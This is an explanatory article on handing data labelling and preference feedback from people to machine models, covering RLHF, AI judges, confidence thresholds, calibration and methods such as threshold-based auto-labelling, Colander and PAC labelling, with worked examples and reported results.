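# Handing labelling and feedback from people to machines when training AI models

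## Who labels training data, and how machines came to share the work

Data labelling means attaching answers, called labels, to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A label may be a category (this email is spam), a score, or a choice between two responses to the same question. People, either crowd workers or hired experts, used to supply nearly all labels, but models now supply a growing share. A machine label is one that a model produced and that stays in the dataset. Handoff means passing labelling or feedback work from people to a model, for some or all items. Researchers check the quality of machine labels by comparing them with expert labels, which are human labels that they treat as correct for the comparison, even though experts also make mistakes.

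### What labels are for

The simplest use of labelled data is training a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Somebody labels several thousand emails as spam or not spam, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels. The model then sorts unlabelled emails.

Language models need labels only after pretraining, their first and largest round of training. Pretraining requires only text, because the task is to predict the next word. A pretrained model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was" named George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders and calendar trivia. A model with further training answered in two sentences. That further training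 starts with fine-tuning on example questions paired with good answers. The label is the whole answer, which the model learns to imitate.

For many requests there is no single right answer to imitate, and it is easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. This is the reason for using preference pairs, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The better response need not be correct, and may just be clearer or less wrong than the other. Some datasets also record the strength of the preference. HelpSteer3, one of the data sources for the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, has scores from –3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Training often reduces such scores to a simple choice of one response over the other.

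A reward model learns from these pairs to give any response a score. Write r for the score and σ for the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(–z)), which turns any number into a probability. The model's estimate that the chosen response beats the rejected one is σ(r_chosen – r_rejected), and training minimises

loss = –log σ(r_chosen – r_rejected).

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, the estimated probability that it would be chosen is 0.88 and the loss is small, about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the estimate is 0.12 and the loss is about 2.13, so training raises its score relative to the other. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

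Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. Developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between pairs of responses, and train a reward model on those preferences. The language model then generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. People judge a limited number of pairs, and the reward model extends their judgement to the far larger number of responses generated in training.

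Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of preference pairs but without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, raising the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both methods need a person or a machine to judge which response is better.

### When the model is unsure

Labels cost money, so researchers looked early for ways to use fewer of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer messages to sort into complaints and enquiries. A model trained on a small starting batch of labels assigns each message a category and a score for how confident it is. Its confidence is high for 950 messages, but it is close to guessing on the other 50. In active learning, people label those 50, because the model would learn little from labels for the rest. The model then trains again with the new labels.

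Selective prediction instead uses the same scores to decide whether the model answers. Here, the model would sort the 950 messages it is confident about and abstain on the other 50.

With active learning alone, people still produce every label. The model's uncertainty determines which messages they see, and the company ends up with a better model. The machine takes over some of the labelling only when somebody keeps the model's answers to the other 950 messages as labels. Its coverage, the share of items it labels, is then 95%.

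Whether this is wise depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, labels scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If the model is well calibrated and the 950 messages have an average score of 0.98, about 19 of the labels will be wrong. If its scores are inflated and its true accuracy on those messages is 90%, 95 will be wrong, and no one could tell from the scores. The only way to find out is to have people label a random sample, called a validation set, and count the model's errors.

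*Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) includes a toy experiment that shows how much the results of these techniques can differ. The data points lie on two concentric circles, one for each category, and the available models can only draw a straight line. No straight line can separate the circles, so even the best one mislabels half the points. Active learning still produces a straight line, however well it chooses which points to have labelled. Withholding labels where the model's confidence is low reduces the errors, but then only about a quarter of the points get a label. The auto-labelling procedure studied in the paper keeps the labels judged reliable, removes those points from the pool, and fits a new line to the rest. It labelled nearly all the points with less than 1% error.

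The case is artificial and assumes that the human labels are perfect. But it shows why one shouldn't judge a labelling system by the quality of the model inside it, because a poor model can label part of a dataset very well, provided there is a reliable way to tell which part.

### Four forms of handoff

In the most cautious arrangement, the machine labels items for which its confidence is above a set threshold, and people label the rest. Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues (2024) call this hybrid labelling in *Hands-On Tutorial*. They also say automatic methods cannot entirely replace human annotators, for instance on subjective or culture-specific material. Most of them work for Toloka, a company that sells labelling, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

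In other projects, AI drafts the labels and people check them. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a project that trains robots on recorded demonstrations of handling objects, uses AI to describe each recording and divide it into subtasks. Annotators then correct descriptions, move the boundaries between subtasks, fill in missing objects, or mark a recording for removal. They review only part of the data, inspecting samples and concentrating on items that automatic checks have flagged or that the AI labelled with low confidence.

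The line between this arrangement and the previous one is less clear than its name suggests. An item that nobody inspected has a machine label, even if people checked other items in the dataset, and a dataset can be called "human-verified" when nobody looked at most of it. *HiFi-UMI* handles this sensibly by recording, with every sample, where its annotation came from and whether anyone reviewed it.

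The machine may also label everything. People still write the instructions and may test a sample of the results, but no item needs a person's review before it is used. This method costs the least per label, but it gives people the fewest chances to catch errors before training begins.

Finally, a language model may act as an AI judge of another model's responses. It compares two answers or scores one, and its verdicts replace human preferences in training, which is called AI feedback. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The criteria include whether the response contains exactly five, whether each comes from a different culture and period, and whether the language "stimulates curiosity". A script could almost settle whether there are five artefacts,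 but whether the language stimulates curiosity is a matter of opinion, and so is the expert label that would be used to check the judge.

### From self-training to AI feedback

The idea of letting a model learn from its own answers is about sixty years old. Vishwakarma and colleagues trace automatic labelling to Fralick's "teacher-less training" of 1967, while *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) credits Scudder in 1965. This work grew into a method called self-training. As *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes it, a classifier learns from a small labelled set, then labels the unlabelled examples on which its margin of confidence exceeds a threshold. The next classifier learns from these and the human-labelled examples together, and the cycle repeats. The machine's answers are commonly called pseudo-labels, a name that comes from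 a 2013 paper by Lee.

Self-training uses pseudo-labels to improve a classifier, and developers can discard them afterwards. Commercial auto-labelling made the labels the product, so errors in them matter more, because datasets outlast models. The image collection ImageNet was still a standard benchmark some fifteen years after its creation, and an error in such a dataset can affect models built after the error was made. The procedure that Vishwakarma and colleagues analyse also differs from self-training in that it never uses machine labels to train the model that does the labelling.

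Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk let researchers split a dataset into small paid tasks for large numbers of people. Crowdsourcing and hiring experts became the normal ways to build training data, but human labelling was still slow and expensive at the scale that newer models needed. Products such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth and a rival from Samsung SDS therefore began to use a model's predictions as labels for part of the data. Vishwakarma and colleagues complain that many of these systems come with so little public information about how they work that a buyer cannot tell how far to trust the resulting dataset.

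Human feedback on a model's behaviour has a separate, shorter history. In TAMER, an early system, people scored an agent's actions one after another, and the system learned a reward model from the scores. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used people's preferences between pairs of behaviours to train agents on Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three-step method for language models in 2022, and the release of ChatGPT at the end of that year made the method famous.

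Models began replacing the human judges almost at once. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, had a model compare responses against written principles and introduced the name for the practice, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert dates the wider change to GPT-4-class models, which he considers far more consistent judges than earlier models.

Price was another major reason for the shift to machines. One estimate puts a single human preference label at about $1 or more in 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, against less than one cent for a judgement from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For a dataset of 82,000 pairs, the size that *Nemotron-Cascade* used, human labels would cost at least $82,000 and machine labels less than $820. These prices are rough and the two kinds of label are very different, but the gap is wide enough that many groups without a budget for human data could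 enter the field.

### How far developers now rely on machine labels

*SAM 3* (2025) is one of the most detailed recent developers' reports on labelling as it is being handed from people to machines. SAM 3 is Meta's model for finding and outlining every instance of a named thing, such as a striped cat, in images and video. Its training data pairs images with short phrases and with masks, which outline the objects that match each phrase.

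At first a machine proposed the masks, and people checked whether each mask was good and whether any instance had been missed. This phase produced 4.3 million image–phrase pairs. Meta then fine-tuned its language model Llama 3.2 on those human judgements to create AI verifiers, which took over both checks on many items while people worked on the hardest cases. This second phase added 122 million pairs, and a third, which extended the method to new kinds of image, added 19.5 million. Meta also built another dataset that the finished system labelled with no human involvement.

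People went on handling difficult items throughout, so machines did not label all of the 97% of pairs that date from after the first phase. The AI verifiers do not seem to explain the whole increase in volume. Meta says that they roughly doubled throughput compared with human annotators, but the volume grew about 28-fold between the first phase and the second.

The check on mask quality was easier to hand over to machines than the check for missed instances. On new kinds of image, the mask-quality verifier worked well without extra training, but the verifier that looked for missed instances needed some fresh human supervision each time. For the most demanding part of its test set, where the aim was to measure human performance, Meta had three people annotate every pair.

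The strongest recent claim about reducing human labelling for language models comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Tasks with checkable answers, such as code that must pass tests, need no judge because simple rules can supply the reward. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the conventional reward model and the "extensive human annotation" it requires. Instead, the model being trained scores responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but it doesn't say how many, and the assessment is its own.

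NVIDIA's reports describe a greater mix of human and machine feedback. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used an AI judge in its RLHF stage, but NVIDIA had trained this judge on preference data that included HelpSteer3, some synthetic safety data, and human votes from Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous models. Human preferences therefore influenced the model indirectly, through the judge.

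The 82,000 response pairs in *Nemotron-Cascade* include 10,000 that people annotated for HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3. NVIDIA generated additional pairs by prompting a stronger model to write a bad response and a weaker model to write a good one. In one version, the stronger model received a slightly altered question, so its response did not properly answer the original. Nobody has to compare the responses in these pairs, because the method determines which one is labelled as better.

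By October 2026, the term "human feedback" no longer reliably showed who did the judging. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) still describes training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a generative reward model (a language model that writes out its evaluation) and "newly collected preference data". Lambert finds that machine-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in instruction data, except for some of the hardest problems. He also finds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and disclose little about it. He writes that the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

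## Confidence thresholds: which items the machine may label

The hard part of hybrid labelling is choosing the confidence threshold. If it is too high, people still do nearly all the work, and if it is too low, many errors enter the dataset. Since the model's confidence scores may overstate its accuracy, somebody has to use human labels to measure how often the model is wrong above each possible threshold.

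Vishwakarma and colleagues defined the procedure precisely, modelling it on commercial products such as Amazon's, and called it threshold-based auto-labelling. They wanted to know when a buyer can rely on the labels, and they stress that they did not invent the procedure and are not promoting it.

### The labelling loop

The procedure needs a pool of unlabelled items and a tolerance, which is the largest machine-labelling error that the buyer will accept, such as 5%. People first label two random samples from the pool. One is a small seed set for training. The other is the validation set, which the model never trains on. The following steps then repeat:

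1. Train a model on all the human training labels collected so far.
2. Run the model on the validation set. For each candidate threshold, find the items that score at or above it and count how many of them the model gets wrong. Discard any threshold that has too few validation items above it for a usable estimate.
3. Pick the lowest remaining threshold at which the observed error, plus a safety margin, is within the tolerance. If there is none, the machine labels nothing in this round.
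4. Apply the threshold to the pool. Items at or above it keep the model's answer as their label and leave the pool.
5. Remove the validation items that score at or above the threshold as well.
6. Have people label a new batch from the rest of the pool, chosen from items the model is unsure about, and add these labels to the training set.

The loop stops when the pool is empty or the labelling budget runs out. The finished dataset contains both human and machine labels.

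Step 5 removes the easy validation items, even though their labels are good, so that the validation set stays similar to the pool. After the first round, the pool contains only items that the first model was unsure about. If the easy validation items stayed, the next model would get nearly all of them right, and its estimated error would be low even if it did badly on the hard items still waiting for labels.

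Step 1 uses only human labels, so a wrong machine label stays in the dataset but doesn't affect later labels, whereas in self-training it could.

Two numbers describe the result. If the pool has N items, the machine labels N_a of them, and m of those labels are wrong, then

coverage = N_a / N

machine-labelling error = m / N_a.

The goal is the highest coverage that keeps the error within the tolerance. The error is the share of machine-labelled items that are wrong, not the share of the whole dataset. If the machine labels 4,000 items out of 10,000 and gets 120 wrong, coverage is 40% and the error is 3%, although only 1.2% of the dataset has a wrong machine label. Counting all the machine's mistakes would mean having people label everything, so in practice people estimate the error from the validation set.

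### Choosing a threshold: an example

Suppose the pool has 10,000 items, the error tolerance is 5%, and people have labelled 500 validation items. At a threshold of 0.9, 200 validation items qualify and the model is wrong on 6 of them, an error of 3.0%. The uncertainty in this estimate is usually measured by the standard error, √(p(1 – p)/n), where p is the observed error and n the number of items. Here it is √(0.03 × 0.97/200), or about 1.2 percentage points. Adding it to the observed error gives 4.2%, which is below 5%, so the threshold passes.

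At a confidence threshold of 0.8, 300 items qualify and the machine labels 14 of them wrongly. The observed error of 4.7% is within the tolerance, but adding one standard error raises it to 5.9%, so this threshold fails. The machine therefore labels everything that scores at least 0.9, which should be about 4,000 items with about 120 mistakes.

Without the margin, the threshold of 0.8 would have been chosen, and the machine would have labelled about 6,000 items. The labels on the extra 2,000 would have been much worse than the average for all 6,000. The machine mislabelled 8 of the 100 validation items between 0.8 and 0.9, but the average error above 0.8 is lower because the labels above 0.9 are better.

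Adding one standard error to the estimated error is a modest precaution. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the true error will still be above the padded estimate about one time in six. Searching through many thresholds increases this risk, because the lowest one that passes may have passed by chance. The next round also starts with only 300 validation items, all from the harder part of the data.

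### Why a poor model can label most of a pool

The model's error above the threshold, which the validation set measures, can be very low even when the model is bad overall. The geometry of the two-circles experiment explains how straight lines that are wrong on half the points could still label nearly all of them correctly. A line can cut off a piece of the outer circle that lies farther out than any point of the inner one, so every point in that piece has the same label. The machine labels and removes the piece, and in the next round a new line cuts off another. Once the outer circle is gone, all the remaining points have the same label.

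The same thing happened with four clusters at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite clusters share a label. The best straight line misclassifies a quarter of the points, but the loop labelled almost all of them with an error close to 1%.

Vishwakarma and colleagues also tried a linear model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model was never very good, with an error on test images of 21.4% in an early round and 9.8% in a late one. The loop still labelled 62.9% of the pool, and 98.0% of those labels were right.

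This result used 1,600 training labels and 12,000 validation labels for a pool of 48,000 images, so people supplied 13,600 labels and the machine about 30,000. The machine still saved people work, but much less than the 1,600 training labels alone would suggest.

### What the validation set costs

The paper's main theorem gives a limit on the machine-labelling error that holds with probability at least 1 – δ, where δ is the risk of failure one is willing to take. Without its constants, the limit for a run of k rounds is

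error observed on the validation set + complexity term + √(log(k/δ)/n_v) + a similar allowance for the machine-labelled items,

where n_v is the number of validation items available in each round. The last allowance shrinks as the machine labels more items, so it rarely matters in a large pool.

The complexity term (Rademacher complexity, in the paper) measures how easily the chosen family of models and thresholds could fit random labels. The limit includes this term because it has to hold for whatever model and threshold the loop selects, including a pair that looks good on the validation set by luck. A simpler family needs fewer validation labels for the same assurance, which is one reason to label with a simple model and train a more complex one on the finished dataset.

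Because of the other validation term, √(1/n_v), a strict tolerance requires many validation items. Ignoring constants, reducing this term to ε takes n_v = 1/ε² items, which is 100 for a tolerance of 10%, 400 for 5%, and 10,000 for 1%. Opinion polls have the same problem, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents.

Vishwakarma and colleagues also prove that the method can't do much better than this. For errors of a given variance, if the validation set is smaller than a quantity proportional to 1/ε², the true error has at least a one-in-four chance of exceeding the observed error by more than ε. They suggest that avoiding this requirement would take something other than thresholds and ordinary validation, such as actively choosing the test items.

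The squared rule is pessimistic when mistakes are rare, because rare mistakes have a low variance. With 400 items, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for a model that is wrong half the time, but only 0.5 points for one that is wrong 1% of the time. As the validation set grew, the worst error in 25 runs on artificial data fell at about the rate the theorem predicts and stayed below the theorem's limit.

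The experiments on real data show how much the cost depends on the task. For IMDB, the model had to sort film reviews into positive and negative, with a pool of 20,000 reviews and 500 training labels. For Tiny-ImageNet, it had to sort small pictures into 200 kinds of object, with 10,000 training labels. The table gives averages over repeated runs, with and without a safety margin.

| Dataset and tolerance | Validation labels | Coverage, no margin | Error, no margin | Coverage, with margin | Error, with margin |
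|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 5% | 200 | 83.1% | 4.8% | 68.2% | 2.3% |
| IMDB, 5% | 1,000 | 92.9% | 4.7% | 70.3% | 1.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 2,000 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 6,000 | 17.3% | 14.2% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 8,000 | 36.4% | 14.0% | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 10,000 | 43.8% | 13.4% | 32.2% | 9.0% |

IMDB was an easy case. A model trained by active learning mislabelled only 6.6% of the remaining reviews when it labelled all of them, so there were few errors for the threshold to filter out. Even 200 validation labels were enough to meet the tolerance on average.

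On Tiny-ImageNet, the loop labelled nothing when it had only 2,000 validation labels, probably because there were so many categories. The experiments set a separate threshold for each of the 200 categories, which left about 10 validation labels per category, too few to estimate a threshold. Without a margin, the loop missed its 10% tolerance at every larger size of validation set. With a margin, it needed at least 8,000 validation labels to meet the tolerance. With 10,000 validation labels, people had supplied 20,000 labels in all and the machine added about 32,000, which left more than half the pool unlabelled.

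These experiments used a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation, whereas the worked example used one standard error. The results suggest that this is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong outcome, which, unlike the standard error, does not shrink as the validation set grows. Under that interpretation, a 5% tolerance allows an observed error of only about 1.7%, close to the 1.6% in the table. A margin that stays this strict would also explain why five times as many validation labels added only two points of coverage on IMDB.

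More training labels let the machine label more items, but they don't make the estimate of its error more reliable. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the validation set fixed at 10,000 and the margin in place, raising the number of training labels from 2,000 to 10,000 increased coverage from 17.5% to 32.3%, while the error stayed near 9%. People label training items because the model is unsure about them, so those items are harder than average and would distort the error estimate if reused for validation. In practice, the validation labels come from the same pool as the training labels and remain in the finished dataset as human labels.

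Repetition also doesn't always help. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 10,000 validation labels and a margin, the loop covered 32.2% of the pool, against 22.0% for active learning followed by a single threshold. But on artificial data that a straight line can separate perfectly, with 2,000 validation labels and no margin, the single threshold had an error of 0.7% against the loop's 1.3%, at slightly higher coverage. The loop helps most when the model doesn't fit the data well, as with the circles.

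### Why raw confidence misleads

Confidence thresholds work only if right answers score higher than wrong ones. Otherwise, a larger validation set measures the error rate more accurately but doesn't lower it. Vishwakarma and colleagues found this problem with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network was right about half the time, but with a 10% tolerance and 10,000 validation labels, coverage never exceeded about 6%, because right and wrong answers had similar scores.

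The usual confidence score comes from a function called softmax. A neural network produces one raw number for each category, and softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is used as the confidence score. Training pushes the correct category's number towards 1 on each training example, and continues to do so after the network gets them all right. A large network can easily reach that point on a few thousand examples. Its high scores then reflect how well it has fitted those examples, and it often gives equally high scores to wrong answers on new ones.

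Auto-labelling is especially prone to this overconfidence because it starts with few human labels. Amini and colleagues describe the same problem in pseudo-labelling. Even a very high threshold relies heavily on a confidence score that a small training sample may have biased.

Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pearls from Pebbles*, measured the effect in a single round of labelling on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on 4,000 images until it made no mistakes on them, but it was only about 55% accurate on new images. They had 1,000 validation labels and set an error tolerance of 5%. With softmax scores, the machine labelled 2.9% of the pool, and 10% of those labels were wrong, twice the tolerance. At that coverage, only about 29 of the 1,000 validation items would be above the threshold, which is too few to set it reliably.

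The standard remedy for overconfidence is calibration, which adjusts the confidence scores to match the model's accuracy. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by one constant before applying softmax. Here it raised coverage to only 4.9%, and the error rose to 14%.

Calibration did so little because it matches scores to accuracy, while a threshold is useful only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A model that is right on 55% of items and gives every answer a score of 0.55 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can pick out its right answers. A model that gives every right answer 0.6 and every wrong answer 0.5 is terribly calibrated, because answers with those scores should be right 60% and 50% of the time, but a threshold of 0.55 would separate them perfectly.

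A threshold uses only the order of the scores. With two categories, temperature scaling does not change that order, because it stretches or squeezes every score in the same direction. With ten categories, some items may change places, but the method is not designed to move wrong answers below right ones.

### Learning a better confidence score

*Pearls from Pebbles* proposes Colander, a method that learns a confidence score specifically for choosing which items the machine may label. After each round of training, Colander keeps the classifier fixed and randomly splits the validation set in two. It trains a small second network on the first part. This network takes the outputs of the classifier's last two layers, which contain more information than the final scores, and computes a new confidence score for each answer.

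The small network's training goal follows directly from what a labelling system is for:

minimise – coverage + λ × machine-labelling error,

where λ sets how heavily errors count against coverage. Both quantities depend on whether each item is above or below the threshold, and such a yes-or-no condition gives gradual training nothing to work with. Colander therefore replaces it with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. This makes it possible to learn the score and the thresholds together.

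For labelling, the procedure replaces the learned thresholds with new ones estimated on the second part of the validation set, which played no role in learning the score. Without this separation, the small network could look excellent only because it was tested on items it had been fitted to. The size of each part is a compromise. When Vishwakarma and colleagues used more of the validation set to learn the score, the machine-labelling error rose because fewer items were left for setting the thresholds.

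In the single-round CIFAR-10 test, the learned score gave 50% coverage with an error of 3.4%, while softmax gave 2.9% coverage with the same classifier. Only about 55% of the classifier's predictions were right, so the learned score had found most of the images that the classifier labelled correctly.

The full loop, with several rounds and an error tolerance of 5%, gave similar results. With ordinary training, softmax scores covered 14.0% of CIFAR-10 with an error of 4.8%, while Colander covered 78.5% with an error of 3.0%. Switching from softmax to Colander also raised coverage from 48.2% to 80.6% on a set of news posts in 20 topics, where the error fell from 6.0% to 2.5%, and from 32.6% to 59.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, where the error fell from 11.1% to 1.4%. On MNIST, softmax already covered 85.0%, and Colander covered 95.6% at about the same error.

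In the same runs, calibration methods also usually increased coverage, but most exceeded the error tolerance. Temperature scaling covered 60.7% of the news posts with a 9.7% error rate. Two training methods designed to rank right answers above wrong ones gave little benefit. Vishwakarma and colleagues think one failed because it learns from the mistakes a model makes during training, and a model with few training examples soon stops making any.

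These are large gains, but the method's developers reported them, on benchmarks whose labels they already had. The tests also used many human labels. For CIFAR-10, the budget allowed up to 10,000 for training, 8,000 for validation and 2,000 for choosing the method's settings, while the pool to be labelled had 40,000 images. In further tests, Colander's coverage held up with smaller validation sets, so a real project might need fewer validation labels. It would still need some, which Vishwakarma and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

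### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that every item has one correct label and that people always supply it. Neither assumption is true of most labelling work, and the consequences depend on what kind of mistakes people make.

Suppose there are two categories, the machine is wrong on 3% of the items above a threshold, and people mislabel 5% of the validation items at random. The machine and human labels will then disagree on about 7.7% of the items (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05), so the threshold fails a 5% tolerance even though the machine's true error rate is within it. Random human error like this wastes money, because people label items the machine could have handled, but it doesn't cause bad machine labels to be accepted.

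Mistakes that people make consistently are more dangerous. If annotators always file sarcastic complaints as enquiries, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and validation labels from the same annotators won't reveal the mistake. The measured error could be close to zero even though every sarcastic complaint has the wrong label. The procedure guarantees only agreement with the people who labelled the validation set. For questions without a single right answer, such as whether a comment is rude, it couldn't guarantee more than that.

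The other main assumption is that the pool is fixed. The validation items are a random sample from the pool, so we can use the error on them to estimate the error on the rest. If a company sets a threshold using its January messages, that estimate no longer applies to messages that arrive after a product recall in March, even though the model may well be just as confident about them. The company needs a fresh validation sample, which is the expensive part, so reusing an old threshold saves less than it seems to.

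Even when both assumptions hold, the error tolerance applies only to the average. An error rate of 3% on 4,000 items means 120 wrong labels, which could all be in one small category. Setting a separate threshold for each category helps, but each category then needs its own validation items, which is why Tiny-ImageNet needed so many.

### Thresholds in work from 2025

Some projects still use fixed thresholds. *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) has a language model look for solar panels in images and give both a likelihood that panels are present and a confidence in its answer. The project estimates that accepting answers with a likelihood of at least 0.90 and a confidence of at least 0.80 would label 65–70% of the images without human review. It expects over 95% of the accepted answers to be correct and the work to take about 17 hours instead of 50. These estimates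 are for one collection of images, so a project in another region would need to check both cut-offs again. A language model's stated confidence may also not be reliable enough to use this way.

Strict thresholds can also produce worse training data. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) compared thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for models that draw boxes around objects in images, using 11 combinations of labelling model and dataset, then trained new detectors on the resulting labels. The 0.8 threshold gave the highest precision, the share of machine-drawn boxes that were correct, but was the worst on every other measure. The best detectors came from labels made at 0.2. Recall, the share of real objects that got a box, predicted how good a detector would be.

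A likely reason is that nobody labelled what the machine left out. In the loop described above, an item below the threshold goes to a person, but in a fully automatic system for finding objects, a rejected box is discarded and the new detector learns that there is nothing in that part of the image. A high threshold replaces wrong boxes with missing ones, and in these experiments the missing ones did more harm. Aiming for low machine-labelling error therefore makes sense only if somebody handles the items the machine leaves unlabelled.

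Researchers have also looked for more rigorous ways to choose the threshold. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses two simple rules as baselines. One accepts an item whenever the model's uncertainty is below the error tolerance, so a 5% tolerance would mean accepting anything with a confidence of at least 0.95. This needs no validation set, but it relies on the model's own confidence scores, which can be badly wrong if the model is overconfident. The other rule picks the lowest threshold whose observed error on human-labelled data is within the tolerance. This is the loop's step 3 without the safety margin, and it would have chosen 0.8 in the worked example. The paper classes this rule as a heuristic.

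*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) sets the threshold from an upper confidence bound on the error, so the error has at most a stated chance of exceeding the tolerance.

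## Guaranteeing an error rate and choosing the cheapest split

A buyer may want a stronger guarantee than a threshold that usually keeps the error near the tolerance. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, by Emmanuel Candès, Andrew Ilyas and Tijana Zrnic of Stanford University, presents a method called PAC labelling that provides one. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, at most a chosen share of the finished dataset, such as 5%, has a wrong label. PAC labelling uses the answers and confidence scores of an existing model, such as a commercial language model, rather than training a new one. It decides which answers to keep, and experts label the rest.

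### How the guarantee works

The loss at a given confidence threshold is the number of items at or above it that the machine gets wrong, divided by the number of items in the whole dataset. Lowering the threshold lets the machine label more items, so the loss can only rise or stay the same. Anyone who knew the loss at every threshold would lower the threshold until the loss was about to pass 5%.

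Measuring the true loss would require labelling everything, so the method estimates it from a sample and adds a margin to get an upper confidence bound. For any single level of machine confidence fixed in advance, the true loss has at most a 5% chance of being above the bound. The method works down from the highest level and stops at the first one where the bound exceeds 5%. The machine labels everything above that level, and experts label the rest.

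To prove this, let the critical level be the highest one at which the true loss exceeds 5%. The finished dataset's true loss can exceed 5% only if the procedure went past that level, and it goes past only if it finds a bound of 5% or less there. Such a bound would be below the true loss, and the chance of that at the critical level is at most 5%.

A dataset can have thousands of confidence levels, and some of their bounds will probably be too low, but only the bound at the critical level has to hold. Above that level the true loss is acceptable whatever the bound, and the procedure never goes below it unless the bound there fails. Nobody knows which level is critical, but the dataset and the model determine it before sampling begins, so a lucky sample can't change it.

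The threshold loop in the previous section lacks this protection. Its error rate is the share of machine-labelled items that are wrong. Lowering the threshold can raise or lower that share, so there is no single critical level.

### The sample and the bound

To estimate the loss, the procedure draws items at random from the whole dataset and tosses a weighted coin for each to decide whether an expert labels it. If an expert finds a machine mistake on an item that had a one-in-four chance of review, it counts as four mistakes, which keeps the estimate right on average. Weighting the coin lets experts label more of the items where mistakes are likely, although giving every item the same chance also works. The guarantee relies only on the randomness of the draws and coin tosses, so it needs no assumption about where the data came from.

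For m sampled items, the simplest upper bound is

observed loss + z × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the sampled losses and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose experts label all of 1,000 sampled items and the target is 5%. At one confidence level, 35 of the 1,000 are at or above the level and have a wrong machine label. The observed loss is 3.5%, s is √(0.035 × 0.965), or 0.184, and the margin is about one percentage point. The bound is about 4.5%, so this level passes. At a lower level the count has risen to 42, the bound is about 5.2%, and the level fails. The dividing line is between 39 mistakes and 40, so with a sample of this size the machine has to stop when the observed loss reaches 4%.

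This formula is an approximation and can be too optimistic. In 1,000 repeated runs on each of five text and image datasets, the error at the 95th percentile should have been at most 5%, but it was between 5.1% and 5.9%. A stricter bound, valid for any sample size, brought it down to between 3.8% and 4.7% and saved slightly fewer expert labels.

### What PAC labelling saves

The table shows the results with the stricter bound, a 5% target and 95% confidence. "Saved" is the share of items that no expert labelled, and the PAC error is the 95th percentile over the runs. GPT-4o labelled the text and output its own confidence scores. ResNet-152, an older image classifier, labelled the pictures. The fixed cut-off accepts every answer with a confidence above 0.9.

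| Task | Saved, PAC | Error, PAC | Saved, fixed cut-off | Error, fixed cut-off | Error, machine labels all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% | 37.7% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| Misinformation | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet | 59.6% | 4.7% | 60.3% | 3.2% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet v2 | 39.1% | 4.7% | 46.1% | 4.3% | 35.3% |

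The savings on text are modest. On three of the five tasks, the fixed cut-off saved more labels with a lower error, partly because it doesn't need experts to label a sample. On the other two, its error exceeded the 5% limit, once by a factor of two, and a user without expert labels couldn't have told which tasks those were. The guaranteed method uses the sample to protect against exceeding the limit.

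PAC labelling also works when labels are numbers or shapes and mistakes vary in size. In one test, the machine labels were protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, and the expert labels came from laboratory experiments. The loss was the mean squared deviation between the two. Two experiments on the same protein typically differ by about 0.36. PAC labelling avoided 20% of the experiments when the target loss was 0.36, and 34% when it was loosened to 1.0. Using only AlphaFold's predictions gave a loss of 3.58.

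The error guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are, but bad scores waste money. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) found similar results with a related method on four labelling tasks. GPT-4o's stated confidence did not need to be calibrated for the error to stay near its target, although the most efficient version's error was somewhat above target on ImageNet.

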